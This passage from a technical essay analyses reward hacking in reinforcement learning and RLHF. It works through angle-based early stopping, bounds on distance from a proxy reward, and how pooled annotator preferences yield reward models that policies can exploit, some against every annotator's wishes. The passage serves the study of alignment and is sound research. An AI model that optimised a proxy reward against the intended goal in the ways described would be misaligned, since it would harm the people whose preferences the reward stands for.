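| 0.5 | 60° | No cap |

The radius in the second row is the distance between A and C. The largest loss under C from a switch that A favours is about 7% of the gap, so the cap of 8.7% is fairly tight. The cap exceeds the whole gap once the radius is above about 0.45. The set also contains trivial rewards at a radius of 0.5 or more, because they are exactly 0.5 away from every non-trivial reward.

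U can be much larger elsewhere. If a state is almost unreachable, the polytope is thin in the directions that involve its actions, and W is tiny. A reward that cares only about that state may then lose most of its small gap, however close it is to the proxy by ordinary standards. (A known angle can also help developers decide when to stop optimising, which this cap doesn't do.)

### Where would the radius come from?

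Developers would need the true reward to measure its distance from the proxy. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first relies on the triangle inequality. Developers build a careful stand-in once and establish that it lies within, say, 0.1 of the true reward. Any proxy within 0.05 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward. This works for benchmarks, but when the stand-in is a gold reward model, its distance from what people want is unknown. They also suggest training reward models by several methods and looking for a large cluster of similar ones, which is more likely to be correct. But a cluster shows only how close the models are to one another, and reward models that share an architecture or a dataset may share their mistakes.

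Developers usually know a learned reward's average error on held-out data, but a low error doesn't by itself give a small radius. Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment is B, which gives 2 for staying and nothing for moving. The data come from a program that nearly always stays, and only one transition in a thousand is a move from 0 to 1. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 10 for that move instead of 0, so its average error on the data is 0.01. A policy trained on it always switches, because this earns 10 under the learned reward and always staying earns 4. Under B, always switching is the worst policy and always staying is the best. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.95.

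More generally, let e be the average absolute error and q the probability of the rarest transition in the data. No single reward can be wrong by more than e/q. Two lemmas that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use for soundness then cap the loss from any switch that the learned reward favours at

2e / (q(1 − γ)).

In the example the bound is 40, ten times the whole gap of 4. To guarantee a loss below a tenth of the gap, the average error would have to be at most 0.0001. So for any dataset that covers every transition, a low enough error guarantees a low loss. But for any fixed error above zero, there are datasets with a transition so rare that the learned reward can still lead to the worst policy. For a language model, most possible answers have almost no chance of appearing in the data, so the bound is too large to be useful. Mirage tests the same effect, because neither the random policy nor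 the expert often came near the mirage.

Deriving a radius from demonstrations is just as hard. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour depends continuously on the reward, as in the standard noisy models, two rewards can be almost 1 apart and still produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a person who is nearly indifferent between all options behaves much like someone with the opposite, equally faint preferences, and an observer with a finite sample of behaviour can't tell them apart. Requiring every candidate reward to have the same raw length doesn't help, because a reward with faint preferences can reach that length with enough shaping. Requiring the *stripped* vectors to have the same length would help, because nearly identical behaviour would then imply nearly identical rewards under those noisy models. But this assumes in advance that the person isn't close to indifferent.

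If the set contains the rewards of several people, the radius measures how much they disagree. The two people who share a house value its three rooms at [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. Their rewards are 44 degrees apart, and the room count, [1, 1, 1], lies exactly halfway between them, at a distance of 0.19 from each. No proxy is closer than that to both rewards, so more data can't shrink this radius. If the robot may randomise, it could switch from always cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic and very occasionally the bedroom too. This raises the room count slightly but lowers the first person's return from 3 to just over 1, a loss equal to a third of the gap between a clean house and a dirty one.

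## How far can a proxy be optimised if the true reward lies within a known angle?

The cap on loss that follows from a STARC distance covers every switch between policies, including many that training would never make. Karwowski and colleagues use the same kind of plausible set, every reward function within an angle θ of the proxy, but they also consider the path that training takes. This lets them calculate when to stop training. Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues' theorem about agents of limited capability, gives no way to do this.

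### Why the true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues model training as *steepest ascent*. From its current point in the polytope of visit counts, the program moves in whichever available direction raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope every direction is available, so it moves parallel to the stripped vector of the proxy. If the true reward is less than 90 degrees from the proxy, the true return rises too. Eventually the program reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It then moves along the face in the allowed direction closest to the proxy. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return starts to fall.

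In the two-state environment, let the proxy be reward A, which gives a return of 1 + 4x, where x is the count for moving from state 0 to state 1 and y is the count for moving back. Let the true reward be a new one, E, which gives 4 for moving from 0 to 1, −3 for moving back and nothing for staying, so its return is 4x − 3y. The angle between A and E is 48 degrees. Training starts from the policy that tosses a coin in both states. (The numbers are calculated for this example and are not from the paper.)

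| Point on the path | x | y | Return under A (proxy) | Return under E (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The path reaches an edge | 0.875 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| End: always switch | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

On the first stretch, x and y rise in the ratio 3 to 2. The steepest direction isn't horizontal because distances between visit counts differ from distances on the drawing. At the edge, the program always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 two thirds of the time. To raise x further, it has to return to state 0 more often, so y must rise twice as fast as x. This still increases the reward under A but not under E.

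The return falls along an edge like this one only if the true reward is at a larger angle from the proxy than the edge's normal, the direction at right angles to the edge. Here the normal is 29 degrees from the proxy. Reward C is 4 degrees from A, so the return under C keeps rising all the way to the corner.

No stretch of the path is steeper than the one before it. If one were, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have followed it. As training continues, the path therefore turns further away from the proxy's direction, and a loss of true return becomes more likely.

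If the proxy is almost at right angles to a face, a tiny error is enough to change which policy is optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal, whose true rewards are 0, −1 and 20. Under the true reward, the optimal policy passes through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal one. If the proxy gives the instrumental goal a small positive reward, the optimal policy stays there forever, because reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a long time in the common state. The two reward vectors lie on opposite sides of an edge's normal. They are only about 5 degrees apart if the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is 1 instead of −1.

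### The test for a single step

Let p be the stripped vector of the proxy, let d be a change in visit counts, and let α be the angle between them. The return under a reward falls exactly when that reward is more than 90 degrees from d. The rewards in the plausible set are within θ of p, so the furthest of them from d is at an angle of α + θ. No return in the set falls if and only if α + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos α ≥ sin θ. The cosine of α is the proxy gain p · d divided by the lengths of p and d. So the return falls under no member of the set exactly when

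(J_p(π′) − J_p(π)) / |F(π′) − F(π)| ≥ sin θ · |p|.

The left side is the *slope* of the step, the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between the visit counts. This result is Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, who state it for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Above 90 degrees, every step lowers the return under some member.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees and p has length 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A step with slope 0.6 passes, because return rises by 0.12 per unit of distance even under the least favourable plausible reward, which is tilted 30 degrees from the proxy, away from the step. A step with slope 0.3 fails. In the plane that contains p and d, the proxy is (1, 0) and the step is (0.3, 0.95). The reward (0.87, −0.5) is 30 degrees from the proxy, and return under it falls by 0.22 per unit of distance. If visit counts vary only in this plane, the step lowers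 return under about a fifth of the plausible reward directions and raises it under the rest.

### The stopping rule

Corollary 1 applies this test during training, which stops before the first step whose slope is less than sin θ · |p|. In the two-state example, the first stretch of the path has a slope of |p|, and the second has a slope of 0.49 · |p|. With θ = 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 · |p|, so training continues to the corner. With θ = 50 degrees, the threshold is 0.77 · |p|, so training stops at the edge, where the return under E is highest on the path.

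The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, including in the conference version. Its loop continues while the slope is *at most* the threshold, so as written, the algorithm would stop before the first step and return the random starting policy. The corollary gives the inequality correctly.

If every step passes the test, the return never falls under any member, whatever algorithm produced the steps. The corollary also states a stronger result, that the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case return. The paper gives no separate proof of this, and it isn't true in general. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each of the three rooms half the time, and the proxy is [4, 2, 1]. Steepest ascent takes it to (1, 0.75, 0.625), then (1, 1, 0.75), then (1, 1, 1). With θ = 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.26 · |p| and the last step has a slope of 0.22 · |p|, so the rule stops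 at (1, 1, 0.75), although (1, 1, 1) has a higher worst-case return.

If every reward is scaled to length 1, the lowest return under any member is 1.261 at that point and 1.264 for cleaning the whole house, so the last step slightly raises the worst-case return. The step fails the test because one member gives the kitchen a small negative value. The return under that member falls from 1.309 to 1.299, though it stays above the worst case. The rule therefore guarantees that no step lowers the return under any member, which is stricter than maximising the worst case.

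Developers could also apply the test to the whole run by comparing the final policy with the starting one. In the two-state example, the straight line from the coin-tossing policy to "always switch" has a slope of 0.91 · |p|, which passes for every θ up to about 66 degrees. Under E, the end of the path is better than the start (1 against 0.5) but worse than the point at the edge. Developers who only want to avoid doing worse than a reference policy can therefore optimise further than those who want to avoid any decline from the peak.

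### Optimising the worst case directly

Early stopping chooses among the policies on one path. Proposition 4 describes the best policy anywhere in the polytope, judged by the lowest return under any reward that is within θ of the proxy and has the same length. Split the visit counts F into a part along p and a part F⊥ at right angles to it. The worst member is the one tilted by θ away from F⊥, and its return is proportional to

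p · F − tan θ · |p| · |F⊥|.

The first term is the proxy return. The second is a penalty for visit counts that the proxy's direction doesn't account for, and it grows with the uncertainty about the true reward. The objective is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave, and any local maximum on the polytope is global.

The zero-point problem with worst-case return appears here too, because the penalty depends on the point from which F is measured. If F is measured from a reference policy π₀, the objective becomes the rule of Petrik and colleagues, which picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over π₀. In the two-state example with θ = 50 degrees, if F is measured from the coin-tossing policy, the best policy is the one at the edge, where early stopping also ends. For the robot with proxy [4, 2, 1] and θ = 15 degrees, the best policy always cleans the attic and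 bedroom, and cleans the kitchen more than 99% of the time.

*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) derives a similar penalty by letting the true reward be any vector within a fixed distance of the proxy. The worst such reward falls furthest below the proxy in the states that the policy visits most, and the robust return equals the proxy return minus a penalty on the size of the visit counts. A policy that spreads its visits evenly therefore has a smaller penalty. If the true reward instead lies within a known angle of the proxy, a policy can concentrate its visits without penalty as long as they line up with the proxy.

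### A tolerance angle for finite policy sets

Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues also adds to the finite case. Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs exist for finite policy sets, but not how much error a proxy can tolerate. I derived the following results from the angle test.

In a finite set of policies, only finitely many switches raise the proxy return. Each has a positive slope, so the smallest of these slopes is also positive. The *tolerance angle* of the proxy is the angle whose sine is this smallest slope divided by |p|. Any true reward within this angle is unhackable against the proxy, and at any larger angle at least one reward is hackable.

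For the robot's eight deterministic policies, assume that every plausible reward is a list of three room values, and measure angles between those lists.

| Proxy | Switch with the smallest slope | Tolerance angle |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | Bedroom and kitchen → attic | 35.3° |
| [1, 1, 0] | Kitchen → attic | 30° |
| [1, 1, 1] | Kitchen → attic and bedroom | 19.5° |
| [1, 2, 3] | Attic → bedroom | 10.9° |

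The room count, [1, 1, 1], has a tolerance angle of 19.5 degrees. The true reward [1, 1.5, 2] is 15.2 degrees away, so it is unhackable, while [1, 1.5, 3] is 24.9 degrees away and hackable. The closest rewards on the boundary have the form [1, 1, 2], where one room is worth as much as the other two together.

A reward outside the tolerance angle may still be safe, because the angle is set by the worst direction of error. The room count is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 0], which is 35 degrees away, and with respect to the rewards of the two people who share a house, which are both 22 degrees away. Developers who knew only the angle would have to reject a proxy that is safe for both people.

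The proxies that strictly rank fewer pairs of policies, such as the attic-only proxy, have larger tolerance angles because there are fewer rankings to get wrong. A larger angle doesn't make the attic-only proxy better, since the true reward must still lie within that angle, and the equal valuation [1, 1, 1] is 55 degrees from the proxy.

Tolerance also shrinks as the number of policies grows. With an odd number n of rooms, the room count's smallest slope comes from giving up (n − 1)/2 rooms to clean the other (n + 1)/2, and the sine of the tolerance angle is 1/n. With 101 rooms the angle is about 0.6 degrees. When visit counts have at least two dimensions, the full policy set contains switches with slopes arbitrarily close to zero, so every non-trivial proxy has a tolerance angle of zero. This agrees with the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

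A training run can be harmless even if the angle for the whole policy set is zero. A robot that starts by cleaning each room half the time and follows the room count by steepest ascent goes straight to cleaning the whole house. Its path never turns, so no reward within 90 degrees of the proxy ever falls. Instead of guessing θ beforehand, developers could calculate the smallest slope along a finished run, convert it to an angle, and ask whether the true reward could plausibly be further than that from the proxy.

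### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the small artificial environments where they had found a drop in true return in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. These were grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and tasks with random transitions, with up to 512 states. They controlled how hard the program optimised either by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward or by choosing actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value. Lowering the randomness in either method moves the policy from a random one towards the best one for the proxy. Finding the exact steepest path required too much computation, so they used these policies as an approximation.

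In the reported experiments, early stopping prevented the drop in every case when the true angle was supplied as θ, although 320 of the 30,400 data points are missing because of numerical failures. Early stopping also lost a large share of the true reward. The table gives the percentage lost when the randomness bonus controlled training, and the other method gave similar figures.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost at least |
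|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a free path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Grid with rewards at the end states | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

Across all of these runs the mean loss is about 26%. Early stopping gained reward in some runs, but it often lost reward even in runs with a drop. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs with a drop, and it shows a gain only where the drop exceeds about a fifth of the range between the best and worst true returns. Most drops were much smaller, and the fit is loose, explaining 23% of the variation. On average in these environments, early stopping lost more reward than the drops it was meant to prevent, and they recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop matters more than performance.

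Losses were smaller when the angle θ was small. In a separate set of runs with random transitions, the size of the drop correlated with the angle (0.29), and the true return tended to peak later for closer proxies (a correlation of −0.34). So a small angle reduces the danger, and less optimisation has to be given up to protect against it.

For rewards of length 1, the paper also gives an upper bound on the loss: the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance travelled. The bound is loose. In the two-state example, if the true reward is C and training stops at the edge, the bound is 1.55 and the actual loss is 0.26. The proof also counts all the distance travelled as movement along the proxy, which is correct only until the path first turns.

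### Who supplies the angle?

The rule needs an upper bound on θ, and its guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. But Skalse and Abate point out that almost all pairs of reward functions are nearly at right angles, so a small θ is a strong assumption. Estimates of reward distances from samples are also unreliable when the data cover few of the possible transitions, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

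In the discussion under Karwowski and colleagues' summary of their paper, a commenter argued that the approach misses the usual cause of reward hacking. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable proxy for fewer snakes until the farms appeared, after which it wasn't even approximately right. The commenter concluded that such cases are failures of generalisation, whereas an angle bound assumes the proxy is a good approximation everywhere.

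One of the authors largely agreed with the diagnosis. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that nobody visits, so a proxy that looks accurate on ordinary behaviour may be at a large angle from the true reward. The dead-snake reward was never close in this sense. The theorem survives the objection, but the practical difficulty moves to θ, because a low average error on ordinary behaviour doesn't bound it.

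Another commenter worried that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose a program plays a Mario game, and the proxy rewards moving right. One possible true reward gives points for falling into a pit. At first, the program learns to move right, which makes it fall more often than pressing buttons at random would. With more training it learns to jump over the pit, which lowers its return under the pit reward. A rule that protects every conceivable reward must therefore stop training before the program learns to jump. Someone pointed out in reply that a bound on the angle excludes rewards this strongly opposed to the proxy. That answers the objection for small θ, but the losses of around 40% in two of the grid environments suggest that the objection still matters for larger θ.

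Stopping early also leaves the policy partly random. At the edge in the two-state example, the program still chooses its action in state 1 by tossing a weighted coin. A third commenter noted that such a policy may be unpredictable and do badly in individual runs, even though its average return is protected.

The other practical obstacle is getting the visit counts. They can be estimated from recorded runs, which takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results, or found by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each action in each state. The rule also needs the stripped vector of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues say that the standard calculation takes too much computation when there are many states, and they describe a less demanding method that they didn't implement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids part of the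 problem by training a classifier to estimate the ratio of a policy's visit counts to those of a reference policy. It is also unclear whether training a language model resembles steepest ascent through visit counts at all, a doubt the commenters also raised.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a way to use the rule when developers can pay for better information about the true reward. Training runs until the next step fails the test. The developers then pay for expert judgements, which give them an improved proxy and a smaller θ, and training resumes. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests for judgements, if repeated requests would shrink θ to zero. The number of requests is finite because the polytope has finitely many faces, so there is some angle below which no face can turn the path against the true reward.

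The proof assumes that θ can shrink to zero, which requires a single true reward that the experts know, so the proof doesn't cover a household whose members disagree.

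## Can the disagreements of human annotators supply the set?

The data behind a reward model already contain disagreement like the household's. Developers collect comparisons from many people and could treat each person's reward function as a member of the plausible set, but they normally pool the comparisons and fit one reward model to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data. It includes who gave the judgement, which instructions they were following, and momentary errors.

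Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer answer X to answer Y, and 30% always prefer Y. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one score, so the best fit puts X ahead by 0.85. The fit would be the same if every annotator chose X 70% of the time. Pooling their choices therefore turns a stable disagreement into a small difference between two scores.

### What a pooled fit returns

An option's *Borda count* is the probability that it beats an option picked at random, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options exactly by Borda count. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Training settles when each option's predicted wins match its recorded wins, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without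 limit. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more recorded wins gets a higher score.

The table recasts an example from one of their proofs as a vote on which single room the robot should clean each evening.

| Share of residents | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average value** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
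| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A majority of annotators prefer the attic to either other room. The fitted reward ranks the bedroom first, however, because annotators prefer the bedroom to the kitchen 90% of the time. A robot that optimises this reward moves from the attic to the bedroom, which raises the proxy return but lowers the average return from 6 to 2.8. This is not a unanimous hack, because 40% of annotators gain from the move. If the developers had not asked about the kitchen, the fitted reward would have ranked the attic first.

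Borda count also implies a choice of scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across people, where a person's percentile for an option is the share of options they value less, counting ties as half. The pooled fit therefore settles the scale problem by default, and strong preferences lose most of their strength. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower rewards to answers that mention it. Compressing strong preferences also stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating everyone else. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

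A better method could not recover the average from the same data. Suppose everyone values X at 0, while half the annotators value Y at 3 and half at −1, so the average value of Y is 1. If the two halves instead valued Y at 1 and −3, the average would be −1, but the annotators would still split evenly between X and Y. This example assumes that annotators choose without error. If they made random errors as the Bradley–Terry model describes, their choices would reveal more, but only if developers asked each annotator the same questions repeatedly.

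### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts the distributions so that independent draws from them reproduce the recorded choices. The distribution should be wide where hidden context matters.

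They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses in one part of the dataset and the more harmless in the other. Because the instruction could be inferred from the kind of prompt, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction. They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher.

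| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the experimenters used its lower end, which works like a worst-case return for each answer. When they used its average, the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one. The method was better at detecting mixed data. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture. The reward models date from 2023, and the experimenters did not train a chatbot against them.

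### Labels without names

Pooled comparisons also don't record which answers came from the same person. In an example from the same paper's appendix, two houses have two residents each. In the first house, one resident ranks the rooms bedroom, attic, kitchen, and the other ranks them in reverse. In the second, one ranks them attic, bedroom, kitchen, and the other again ranks them in reverse. The residents of each house split one to one on every comparison, so the two houses' pooled data are identical.

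Suppose a first choice has value 3, a second choice 2 and a last choice 0, and the robot stops cleaning the attic and tosses a coin to choose between the bedroom and the kitchen. In the first house, where the attic is everybody's second choice, the expected value for both residents falls from 2 to 1.5. In the second house, it falls from 3 to 1 for one resident and rises from 0 to 2.5 for the other. A proxy that rewards the switch is unanimously hackable in the first house, but in the second only one resident loses. No method can distinguish the two houses using only anonymous comparisons.

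A separate distribution for each answer has the same gap. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that such distributions ignore *persistent annotator identity*, meaning that one person's hidden context affects all of that person's answers. For example, the attic reward [3, 1, 1] and the bedroom reward [1, 3, 1] both give 4 for cleaning the attic and bedroom. The pair [3, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 1] has the same distribution for each room, but these rewards give 6 and 2. They regard this as a problem for multi-step tasks but not for single chatbot answers. But a hack involves comparing two policies, so the link between a person's scores matters for single answers too.

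Their method, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), looks for whole reward functions, one for each group, without knowing who belongs to which group.

1. It starts with a random pool of candidate reward functions.
2. It shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them in order. At each one it discards the candidates that rank the two options the wrong way, unless that would discard every candidate.
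3. When one candidate is left, or the preferences run out, it copies a survivor into the next pool. It repeats this with new shuffles until the pool is full.
4. It adds random noise to the candidates and returns to the second step.

Each shuffle puts different people's preferences first, so the pool can keep reward functions that contradict one another. To serve a particular user, developers pick the reward function that best fits a few of that user's comparisons.

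Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that, without noise, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to the recorded preferences. As written, their definition requires a Pareto-optimal policy to satisfy some preference that no other policy satisfies. This is impossible when the comparison covers all policies, because any sufficiently similar policy satisfies that preference too. Under the usual definition, a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate satisfies all the same preferences and at least one more, which is closer to what the algorithm selects for.

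In a small grid where two groups of simulated annotators preferred that an agent use different doors, POPL found a policy for each group, while the comparison method served only one. POPL's jailbreak rate was 17.6% using average scores and 15.0% using the 10th percentile, and its helpfulness accuracy was near 66%. These results are slightly worse than those of the best distributional model, but POPL only had to refit the last layer of an existing reward model. The groups in all these tests were synthetic or came from the two labelling instructions.

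POPL does not solve the problem of the two houses. The pooled data contain every comparison in both directions, so different shuffles can produce all six possible orders of the three rooms. Each house has only two residents, so four of those orders are held by no one in the house. With the values 3, 2 and 0, every policy has the same average return over the six orders, so no switch between policies can lower the return under all of them. Even the coin toss in the first house therefore no longer counts as a unanimous hack. Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator would let developers keep out orders that no annotator holds.

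### A fit that all its annotators reject

Voting theorists call a rule *Pareto-optimal* if it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does. Borda count satisfies this condition, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that the standard fit can violate it when the fitted reward must be a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of each response. This can happen even if each annotator's own reward is such a sum and every annotator ranks every response. Their Theorem 3.1 covers every non-decreasing convex loss that can fall below its value at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

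This example uses their construction, with weights and scores calculated here. The two features are length and accuracy, measured relative to response 5. Three quarters of the annotators give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. The other quarter dislike length, giving it a weight of −1, and ignore accuracy. Everyone compares all six responses and chooses without error. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.68 and accuracy a weight of 0.15.

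| Response | Length | Accuracy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −1.9 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Every annotator prefers response 6 to response 5, but the fitted reward ranks 5 above 6. A program that replaces 6 with 5 therefore commits a unanimous hack against the people who supplied its training data. The hack can be much larger on responses outside the data. For example, making an answer one unit longer and one unit less accurate raises the fitted reward by 0.53 and lowers each group's reward by 1.

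The annotators split three to one on every pair except the last, and a reward for length alone reproduces those splits fairly well. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the unanimous pair has so little effect. When annotators disagree, the loss penalises large score differences in either direction, which effectively limits the size of the weights. Comparisons between very different responses, or in common directions, then have more influence on the fitted weights. Responses 5 and 6, the unanimous pair, are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

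In terms of the cone that rules out unanimous hacks, the fitted reward equals 0.08 times the majority's reward minus 0.61 times the minority's. A negative weight puts it outside the cone of its own annotators. (The proof by Ge and colleagues gives the majority weights that do not produce the ranking it needs, but a larger weight on the second feature repairs it, as in this example. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note that the slip is correctable.)

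A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity also fails for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They show that it holds for linear rewards in an idealised case where comparisons have equal length and point equally often in every direction, which suggests that choosing comparisons more carefully could help. Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference.

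Even an unrestricted reward model is guaranteed to match unanimous preferences only between single responses, not between programs that mix them. Suppose one annotator values three answers at 10, 1 and 0 and always picks the better one. Regularised fitting then spaces the scores evenly, because error-free choices determine only the order. If a program gives the best answer 49% of the time and the worst 51%, switching to always giving the middle answer raises the fitted return slightly but lowers the true return from 4.9 to 1.

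The theorems don't settle how often this happens in practice, because large reward models learn their features as well as the weights, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a linear method that penalises violated preferences on a deliberation dataset with labels for each annotator, and it produced 16.12% fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry fit. That figure combines violations of unanimous and majority preferences, so it doesn't show how often the standard fit overruled everybody.

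### Training for the worst-off group

If developers keep annotator identifiers, they can estimate several reward functions and train against all of them. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with a chosen number of reward models. They then alternate between assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices and refitting each model on its own annotators. At each step of reinforcement learning, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the language model to raise that group's reward. This is the worst-case return criterion, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

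An "impossibility result" for a single reward motivates the max-min policy. It gives a lower bound on a group's *alignment gap*, which is how much worse the policy trained on pooled data scores, under the group's own reward, than the policy trained for that group alone. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than those of other groups, and η is the group's share of the annotators. The pooled policy therefore serves a small and unusual group badly. But if the groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the max-min policy, leaves a gap for some group. The theorem also measures a group's shortfall from its ideal, so it does not imply that training on the pooled reward makes anyone worse off than before.

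To test the method, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. They then trained Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base model's. The single-reward results in this second test come from the ten-to-one mixture.

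| Dataset | Majority, single reward | Majority, max-min | Minority, single reward | Minority, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The majority did slightly better under max-min in all three datasets. In the other mixtures tested, it lost at most about one point. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about seven points, and the minority's consistent gains are more convincing than any small loss to the majority. The loss may not always be this small. In the house where the robot cleans one room each evening, maximizing worst-case return meant cleaning the kitchen, which gave the attic-first resident 3 instead of 12.

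An unknown constant in each group's reward can also determine which group counts as worst off, as with any use of worst-case return, unless developers measure improvement over a reference policy.

### Noise around one truth, or several truths

The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that annotators all judge the same true reward, with some noise. Ge and colleagues object that people can legitimately disagree because they have different values or priorities, and that voting theory suits this case better than estimating one hidden truth. More labels can narrow the set of plausible rewards to one only if the disagreement is noise.

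A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows when pooling is harmless. If each judgement is the answer's average value plus independent noise, drawn from the same distribution for every answer, then the pooled fit ranks answers by their average value, under a mild condition on that distribution. This is roughly the noise view. It fails when an answer is divisive, as the attic was in the vote on rooms.

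The overall rate of agreement doesn't show which of the two views is right. When GPT-3.5 relabelled data under the original instruction, it matched the human label 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project. Either careless labelling or sincere differences in values could produce that figure.

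Pooled data allow one test for a single Bradley–Terry reward, under which the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the vote on rooms, the attic beats the bedroom with 60% of the votes and the bedroom beats the kitchen with 90%, so the attic should beat the kitchen with 93%. It gets only 60%. This mismatch rules out a single reward with Bradley–Terry noise, though some other kind of noise might still explain it. Passing the test is little evidence of a single reward. The two houses with opposed residents pass it perfectly because every comparison there splits evenly, as it would if everybody were indifferent.

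Labels linked to individual annotators are more informative. Developers can ask an annotator the same question weeks apart. If disagreements come from independent noise, annotators will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, but if they come from stable differences in values, annotators will contradict themselves much less often. Developers can also check whether an annotator's answers to some questions help predict their answers to others. This would be impossible if annotators shared one reward and differed only by independent noise, so success would justify fitting separate reward functions.

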